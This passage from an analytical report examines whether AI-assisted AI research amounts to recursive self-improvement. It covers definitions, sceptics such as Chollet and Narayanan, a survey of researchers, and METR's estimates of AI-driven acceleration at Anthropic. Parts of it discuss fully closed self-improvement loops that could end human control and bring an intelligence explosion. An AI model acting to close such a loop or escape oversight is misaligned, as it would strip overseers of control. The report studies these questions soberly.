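However, he doesn't expect runaway gains. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn far more than the next thousand. He also expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and competitors to copy each advance. By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he put more weight on the advantage of being ahead. The best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the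 most from it, so companies would want to release their strongest models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it publicly, and under these conditions it would have lost four months of learning.

Others think learning on the job will need no special breakthrough. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The newsletter Interconnects argues that models with longer working memories and more computing power will soon appear to learn continually. Patel still treated the problem as unsolved in August 2026. If an AI did learn new work as quickly as a capable person, Reed's argument would be much weaker, because a short period of deployment might be enough.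 Reed doubts that anyone could develop such an AI without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

### An explosion spread over many agents and people

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, and they reject the picture of a single system improving itself. In their account, primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions manage things that no member fully understood. They call these earlier changes intelligence explosions too, and expect the next one to involve billions of people working with even more AI agents.

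Part of their evidence comes from experiments they and their colleagues ran on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They found that the models' written reasoning resembled a debate between different points of view. Strengthening this conversational pattern improved the models' accuracy on hard problems. Models also developed more of it when training rewarded only correct answers.

These findings support the idea that disagreement helps reasoning, but they don't show that an explosion would spread across society, because one company could run a million debating agents in its own data centres.

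Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", in models that debate, in people who work with AI and in agents that copy themselves and share out tasks. This is true if "intelligence explosion" means a new social form of intelligence. But they set no rate of progress or threshold, so their claim doesn't conflict with estimates that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining.

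Burtsev's model makes part of their idea measurable. Suppose each improvement at one AI company leads to a further improvement 0.9 times as large at the same company and another 0.2 times as large at a rival, and the same holds for the rival. Counting only the effects within one company, the gains shrink with every round. Across both companies, each round of gains is 1.1 times as large as the last. An observer who studied one company at a time would therefore find no self-sustaining loop, although the industry had one. This is a good reason to include published research, shared tools and staff who change employers in the loop, whether the definition is broad or limited to software.

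### Why software could come first

The main argument for limiting the definition to software is that software has the shortest cycle. Building a chip factory might take two years, which leaves time for eight three-month training runs. If each run doubled the efficiency of an AI company's software, the software would be 256 times as efficient before the factory produced a chip. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that the first systems able to do all AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, using existing chips.

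AI companies will probably automate software research first. They can record their own work and use it as training data, and computers can check many of the results. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

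These are strong reasons to watch software first, but they don't show that the software loop will accelerate by itself. Davidson and colleagues gave that only about even odds. In another of their scenarios, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and the chip loops take over much later. That slowdown would be the end of the explosion under the narrow definition but only a pause under the broad one.

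### One year under two definitions

In the earlier example, a company's effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, with training compute and software efficiency each contributing a factor of three. In an unusual year, AI speeds up software research 1.2 times, so software efficiency grows 3.7-fold. AI also designs chips that provide twice as much computing power per dollar, and customers pay so much for the improved AI that the company can spend 3.6 times as much on chips as it otherwise would have. The pace in the table is the number of normal years of progress made in that year.

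| AI contributions included | Growth in training compute | Growth in software efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 3 | 3.7 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Software research and chip design | 6 | 3.7 | 22 | 1.4 |
| Both, and spending from AI revenue | 21.6 | 3.7 | 81 | 2.0 |

The two definitions lead to different conclusions from the same accounts and test results. If an intelligence explosion requires AI to at least double the pace of progress, one may have begun under the broad definition. None has begun under the narrow definition, because AI's work on software raised the pace by only about a tenth.

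Someone who prefers the broad definition still has to show that better AI brought in the extra money. If investors had supplied it out of optimism, the company would have bought the same chips and progressed just as fast, but AI's own contributions would account for a pace of only 1.4.

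## The view that AI-assisted AI research is ordinary technological progress

A feedback loop that includes chips, customers and rival companies looks a lot like ordinary industrial growth. Manufacturers have long reinvested their profits, and engineers have long used one generation of tools to build the next. Some researchers and writers therefore doubt that "intelligence explosion" describes a distinct event. Most of them accept that AI is advancing quickly and helps its developers. They expect this help to grow without making AI development a fundamentally different kind of process.

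### Tools that build better tools

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. If they add a feature that makes every program it produces run faster, they can run the compiler on its own code and get a faster compiler. The compiler has literally improved itself, but only once, because running the faster compiler on the same code produces the same program again. Any further gain needs a new idea from a programmer.

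Chips and chip-design software form a longer-lasting feedback loop, but keeping up its pace has taken more and more research effort. A feedback loop therefore does not prove that an intelligence explosion is coming.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a general version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that most systems already improve themselves. For example, factories use robots to make better robots, and investors earn returns on their returns. These loops don't lead to explosive growth, he says, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or counteract the gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay's main claims.

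Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. For example, he says a clever person who grew up in the jungle without language or books would achieve very little. He thinks it takes a whole civilisation to build superhuman AI, and that neither a single person nor a single AI system could build something more intelligent than itself. His evidence for diminishing returns comes from science, which he considers perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before.

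Yudkowsky agrees that the world is full of self-improvement if the term covers any process with a positive feedback loop, but he notes that some loops run much faster than others, such as neutrons multiplying in a nuclear weapon. Against the argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings, he cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and within three days taught itself to play Go far better than any person. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a system always needs a civilisation's stored knowledge. However, a program can practise Go alone because every game has a clear winner, and much research lacks such a clear result.

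Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster. He guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would hold them back. Even with such a severe bottleneck, the acceleration would be enormous. His answer to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress only linearly is less convincing. He points to the exponential growth of the world economy, which contradicts the claim, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion either.

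Chollet has since made a more practical objection. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and can't do any 2022 job from start to finish.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy and society over decades, because companies first have to turn new methods into products and people then have to adopt them. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable.

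*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) extends this to AI that improves itself. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model doesn't make patients in a drug trial recover sooner. This is mainly a claim about AI's effects on society, and it could be true even if progress inside an AI company sped up tenfold.

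Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but doesn't believe that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research work Claude leads by arguing that people were conflating several things. A company can delegate tasks without fully automating them, and automate tasks without automating the process that connects them. Even an automated process may not bring faster progress, and faster progress may not lead to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

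Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Narayanan says many companies have since basically reached that point, yet they ship software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it's unclear whether users are much better off. He expects the same in AI research, with AI doing whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

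He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use the same few models may end up with similar ideas.

The comparison with software engineering is good evidence that automating tasks can have disappointing results, but it leaves out how AI research can improve the AI that does the research. A team that uses AI to find a better training method gets a better AI programmer as a result, which doesn't happen when a team uses AI to write payroll software faster.

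Narayanan does treat "full" recursive self-improvement as distinct, because it would run as a closed loop and could end human control. He thinks more capable AI needn't reduce that control as long as people are involved at enough points to oversee AI research. He also thinks regulating full recursive self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power. So even on his view, regulators would need a way to recognise a closed loop, though their concern would be human control rather than the speed of progress.

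### Whose improvement is it?

People at AI companies choose the goals, buy the chips and decide which projects get to use them. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is in this arrangement. Pickering (2026) argues more bluntly in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* that this is AI-assisted development rather than self-improvement, because people still select the objectives, check the data and define the training process from outside.

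Whether AI-assisted research counts as self-improvement depends on what the "self" is. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told an AI agent to improve the quality and speed of a model trained on company data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 37 experiments overnight and improved the model's performance by 19%. Lütke had set the goal, and the agent improved a different model, so no single AI system improved itself. If the "self" is instead all of Shopify, including its staff, then any company that improves its own tools is self-improving.

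Salvaggio also argues that a closed loop would run out of variety. He compares it to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker until the echoes turn to noise. Many AI agents are copies of the same model, so a thousand of them may have much the same ideas. Recent gains have also come largely from training on problems that a computer can mark right or wrong. This method suits coding, but progress in coding doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He cites a test in which agents working on open research questions persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

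The question about the "self" is a good objection to the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but a weaker one to "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require a self, and people could keep choosing goals throughout. Automation also doesn't need a single AI that rewrites itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes many specialised tools that take over routine research work, but still treats the full automation of research tasks as a matter of time.

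Salvaggio's point about variety is harder to answer, because it concerns whether the loop works. If new ideas depend on human judgement and the amount of it stays fixed, adding AI researchers will help less and less. In the growth model, that would mean lower returns to research effort.

### The term and the money

Some critics think AI companies now use the term more loosely because it attracts investors. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on a software consultancy's blog, Matt Heusser (2026) writes that the companies seem to have "subtly changed the definition".

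The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has varied. In a 2008 post quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), Yudkowsky used "recursion" to mean giving an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called researchers' use of AI tools a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but said it wasn't the same as an AI system autonomously updating its own code (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI published its figures on research acceleration in 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

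A lot of money is also at stake. In May 2026 the start-up Recursive announced that it had raised $650 million. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the company's claim that AI that recursively improves itself is the "fastest path to superintelligence". The Next Web (2026) lists the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD among Recursive's backers, and both would gain if such research used more chips.

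Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said the big companies were joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but doesn't show a great leap. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on its pace of progress and withheld the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The report came out less than two weeks before the planned share sale.

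This is a good reason to want outside access to the companies' data. But the criticism that companies have loosened the term applies to some more than others. Anthropic's essay uses the term strictly, to mean full autonomy, while Ord, who doesn't work for an AI company, deliberately uses it much more loosely. Chollet may use it most loosely, since he applied it to robot factories to argue that nothing special was coming.

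### Why this loop might be different

The main reply to the comparison with older tools is that AI may take over a growing share of the work, as Chan and colleagues point out. A compiler translates code and never starts choosing experiments, however good it gets. In an earlier version of the argument, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote that a machine that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

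Amdahl's law implies that research can speed up suddenly even if the share of it done by AI grows smoothly. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI does its part of the work almost instantly. When AI takes over the first 10 hours, the project takes 90 hours and research speeds up by 11%. Later, when people have only 20 hours of work left and AI takes over another 10, the pace of research doubles.

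This calculation assumes that people don't take on new work. Narayanan expects that they will, and Anthropic's engineers did when code review became a bottleneck. If AI research keeps producing new human tasks as fast as AI takes over the old ones, the last 20 hours will never shrink to 10. Nobody has shown that they must shrink, but older tools are weak evidence that they can't, because no older tool could also learn the new tasks.

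A second reply is that a continuous process can still cross a threshold worth naming. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to some number of further neutrons. If that number is 0.99, a burst of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to about 7 after 500 rounds. If it is 1.01, the burst grows to about 145,000. The physics is the same in both cases and the numbers differ by only 2%, but engineers call the point between them, where each neutron leads on average to one more, "critical".

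Some sceptics' arguments presuppose a threshold of this kind. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He may well be right. As in the growth model, crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily be dramatic.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. Its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce models capable enough to overturn claims about what AI can't do. If so, a more capable system might get around some limits that look external today, for example by replacing some drug trials with accurate simulations. But that has to be shown for each limit separately, and some limits, such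 as the law, exist because people want them.

### What 25 researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to discuss such scenarios and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40–60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

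The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. This definition combines a rising pace, a self-sustaining loop and full autonomy, so a participant could doubt the whole scenario because they doubted just one of these.

Only two of the people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The interviews therefore give much more support to the claim that the improvement might not be explosive than to the claim that AI can't improve AI.

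Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and a scientist at a leading company objected to the idea that "one day somebody will try" self-improvement and get it working, expecting it to be much more gradual.

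Participants explained the split in different ways. One company scientist said people inside the labs had seen earlier objections proved false. A professor said academics treat scepticism as a sign of knowledge, and another participant said that raising the subject in a university could put funding at risk. More sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join the companies.

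The study is most useful as a record of the reasons researchers give, and it can't show how common any of these views is. The research team found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts and recommendations, so people interested in the subject were more likely to be asked. Among seven company researchers, one changed answer would move the result by 14 percentage points. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted participants into the groups in the charts. Nobody checked how often a second person would have agreed. The interviews took place before the 2026 measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

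### What would count for or against the view

Many of the milestones that participants said would change their minds are about AI capability. One participant suggested a model that can write 10,000 lines of correct code, and another suggested AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold, but people still disagree. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can attribute almost any such gain to a very good tool.

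The two sides make different predictions about what happens when people have little research left to do. Suppose AI comes to lead nearly all the research tasks at a company whose staff and chips keep growing as before. If AI progress stays close to its old trend, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan's view. If the pace rises more steeply as the human share of the work shrinks, that would be evidence against it. The evidence against it would be stronger if the company stopped adding staff and chips and each generation of models still brought a larger gain in less time.

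A company could also test Salvaggio's claim about variety by leaving some teams of agents to work on training methods for several months without new human direction, while giving other teams regular guidance and the same computing power. If the unguided teams soon began to repeat themselves, human judgement would be an essential input. If they kept finding improvements as quickly as the guided teams, Salvaggio's comparison with microphone noise would look wrong.

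None of these results would settle Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that AI will take decades to transform society. Testing that claim would require looking outside the AI companies, at how soon faster research changed what hospitals, factories and offices do. If a sharp acceleration in AI research transformed them within a year or two, the claim would be wrong.

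## How to tell whether AI caused an acceleration

Most definitions of an intelligence explosion require that AI cause the faster progress, but a chart of benchmark scores can't show why progress sped up. Progress in AI capabilities has already sped up once in recent years, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI doing research.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October of that year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

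The likely cause is a change in training. Around this time, the leading companies began building reasoning models and putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The match isn't exact, since OpenAI released o1-preview, the earliest reasoning model in Epoch AI's data, five months after the estimated change. But AI assistance fits the dates much worse. Anthropic launched Claude Code only in February 2025, and a METR trial that began that month found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

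People can therefore come close to doubling the pace of progress by finding a better method, so a second doubling doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible. Such a speed-up may also be temporary. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can easily use ten times as much the next year, but not once it already uses half. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised estimates, compares the old trend, in which time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year, with a much faster one since 2024. If growth in reinforcement learning explains the difference, the faster trend could end without any change in how much AI contributes to research.

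### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to separate AI's contribution from other causes. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't try out the unreleased models themselves.

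Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline period began around the time of the 2024 speed-up, so the doubling is in addition to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the scores.

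| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and from assuming how test task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The problem is worse at the top of the scale, because Anthropic's models now solve most tasks in many of its benchmarks.

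METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

A slow baseline would also exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic had been progressing 20% more slowly than normal before October 2025, 1.9 times that pace would be only about 1.5 times normal (1.9 × 0.8). METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate might be too high.

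The data on unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise at its old rate. METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline by the date each became available to most employees. A single jump no longer fits well once these models are included.

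### What METR could say about the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, by October 2026.

A burst of hiring or a better training method could plausibly have started the acceleration, and AI could then have kept it going as the models improved. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff described early "signs of life". The 80% is therefore mostly an estimate of how much AI helps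 people do research.

The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Even with full access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

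METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway. The check could have helped show whether AI caused an acceleration, because moving compute from safety work to capabilities research might speed up progress without any help from AI.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude, mainly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

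Anthropic's private estimates were similar to METR's. In August, Anthropic estimated in its public risk report that AI sped up research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed its warning threshold. The agreement between the two organisations provides only modest support because both used Anthropic's data.

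### How much of the current pace depends on AI

Attributing 80% of an *acceleration* to AI is different from attributing 80% of *progress* to it. A simple calculation from METR's two central figures gives AI's share of progress, though the calculation is not METR's own.

Set the earlier pace at 1. The current pace is 1.9, so the gain is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of the gain, it added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the pace without AI would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18. The current pace divided by the pace without AI is then

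*m = 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.61*

and the earlier formula gives

*AI's share of current progress = 1 − 1/m ≈ 38%*

This is a large contribution, but it is less than half. By this measure, AI progress at Anthropic was not yet "largely driven" by AI in October 2026, even though AI had caused most of the recent acceleration. The result changes with both inputs:

| Pace relative to the earlier rate | AI caused 50% of the gain | 80% | 100% |
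|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| 1.9 | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| 2.8 | 32% | 51% | 64% |

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for less than half of total progress even if it caused the whole gain. If AI caused 80% of the gain, which is METR's figure, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for AI to account for more than half.

The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up progress by 10% then, its share of progress today is about 43%. For today's share to reach half, AI would need to have sped up progress by about 30% on average over the baseline period. That seems high, given that METR found no benefit to programmers in a trial in the first half of 2025, but Anthropic's researchers may have gained more than the programmers in that trial.

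In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If AI has helped Anthropic more with these tasks than with others, AI's share of progress in general ability would be smaller than its share of progress on these tasks.

### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

We can estimate how much AI has sped up researchers from how much it has sped up progress. In the model described earlier, Cotra squares the increase in software progress to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times for a doubled pace, then raises this to perhaps 10 because the easier ideas run out sooner. At the old pace, hiring and growth in compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. At the new pace, ideas get harder faster while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain that pace.

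Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. This seems to support Cotra's figure, but METR treats it as very loose evidence.

Redwood Research uses a similar model with different numbers:

*research speed = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45*

This calculation assumes that software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress and training compute for the remaining third. If labour becomes 4 times as effective and compute stays the same, software research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. For overall progress to go twice as fast, labour would have to become about 5.3 times as effective.

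The labour uplift needed to double overall progress depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The required uplift would be about 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and about 21 with 0.3. Redwood Research estimates that the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8.

Anthropic's own figure was much higher. In April 2026 it said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which suggests that the required uplift is about 40-fold. Redwood Research thinks an uplift that large would much more than double the pace. Anthropic may have meant that staff would have to report a 40-fold gain in its survey, in which case the actual uplift required would be lower if staff overestimate their gains.

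Kwa (2026) starts from the amount of code instead. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and they now produce 8 times as much code of the same quality, a standard economic model gives

*labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8*

The uplift is around 3 whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, AI must have sped up coding about 23-fold to produce eight times the code, because researchers would have moved most of their time to other work. If it is a good substitute, a speed-up of about fourfold is enough, because researchers would spend nearly all their time coding.

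The assumption about quality is less secure. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, which would reduce Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, Anthropic's real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Kwa's final estimate is an uplift of roughly 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he expects research speed to double at an uplift of about 3.5. Because part of progress comes from larger training runs, doubling research speed would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast at Redwood Research's proportions.

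These conversions make Kwa's estimate comparable with METR's. With Redwood Research's formula, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Judging by METR's figures for October, AI made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 3.3 under the same formula. In Cotra's model, if software supplies half of normal progress, the same speedup requires an uplift of about 4.9, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The two estimates are roughly compatible if AI became more useful between spring and October, but both imply uplifts well below 12.

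### Why staff report larger gains

The gap may come partly from what people mean by "faster". Redwood Research distinguishes *serial labour acceleration*, which is how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it, from *current work acceleration*, which is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a tool in one day that would have taken 12 days by hand, but the tool is worth only two days of the engineer's normal work. The engineer could truthfully report working 12 times faster, even though AI only doubled the value of that day's work.

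People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's early trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it presented them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. A post by the forum user wunan quotes a similar doubt about an earlier survey, in which Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x.

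METR (2026) has since run a larger and more detailed survey on how much more *value* people produce with AI tools, which should reduce the problem of low-value tasks. Respondents still have to imagine how they would have worked without AI. Surveys can be more useful for tracking change, as long as the question stays the same. Anthropic's figures rose from 2 in late 2025 to 4 in March 2026 and 12 in October, but they came from different groups and methods, so even the trend is uncertain.

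### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial can measure how AI affects the speed of work without relying on anyone's memory or imagination. In METR's trials, experienced open-source programmers list the tasks they plan to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decides for each task whether they may use AI, and compares how long the two groups of tasks take. Any large difference should come from the AI, because the assignment is random.

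In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither of these intervals rules out AI having had no effect.

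METR said in February 2026 that it considers the second set of results unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has one task that takes 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and another that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across both tasks, AI cuts the time from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63%. If the programmer submits only the first task, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

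METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some participants. Some people worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit of AI, but it can't say by how much.

The more useful AI becomes, the harder this kind of trial is to run, because people are less willing to work without it. METR is considering making trials shorter and better paid, giving participants fixed tasks, and assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Fixed tasks would prevent participants from holding back the ones that suit AI best, but might not resemble their real work. Under the last option, people who rely on AI most would be even harder to recruit, because they might have to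 do without it for the whole trial.

Staff would probably object less to a trial that compares a company's newest model with the previous one, as suggested earlier for testing the feedback loop. The trial would still measure researchers' work rather than the pace of AI progress, so the company would need one of the conversions above to estimate the effect on that pace.

### Public discoveries

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should arrive faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR plotted all the public data they could find on discoveries and looked for changes in the trend. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count objectively and the figures are probably already out of date. Improvements to algorithms and other optimisations had not accelerated dramatically.

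Optimisation is the closest of the three to AI software research, so that result is some evidence against a large effect. But the study counts only public optimisations, and AI companies have good reasons to keep their best ones secret. The sharp rise in security flaws is also hard to interpret, since it may partly reflect more people looking for them.

Published papers show even less sign of acceleration. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in figures, tables or theorems per paper in a large public archive. Output per author had risen since November 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, and many more of them mentioned language models, but more papers about AI are not evidence that AI is doing the research. The study dates from June 2026 and covers open academic work, so it can't rule out much faster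 progress inside companies.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests provide a better record of who contributed what. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on the same hardware. Contestants can change only the training method, so faster times come from better software. METR studied the contest in April 2026 because the task resembles real AI research and the public record lets researchers compare human and AI contributions.

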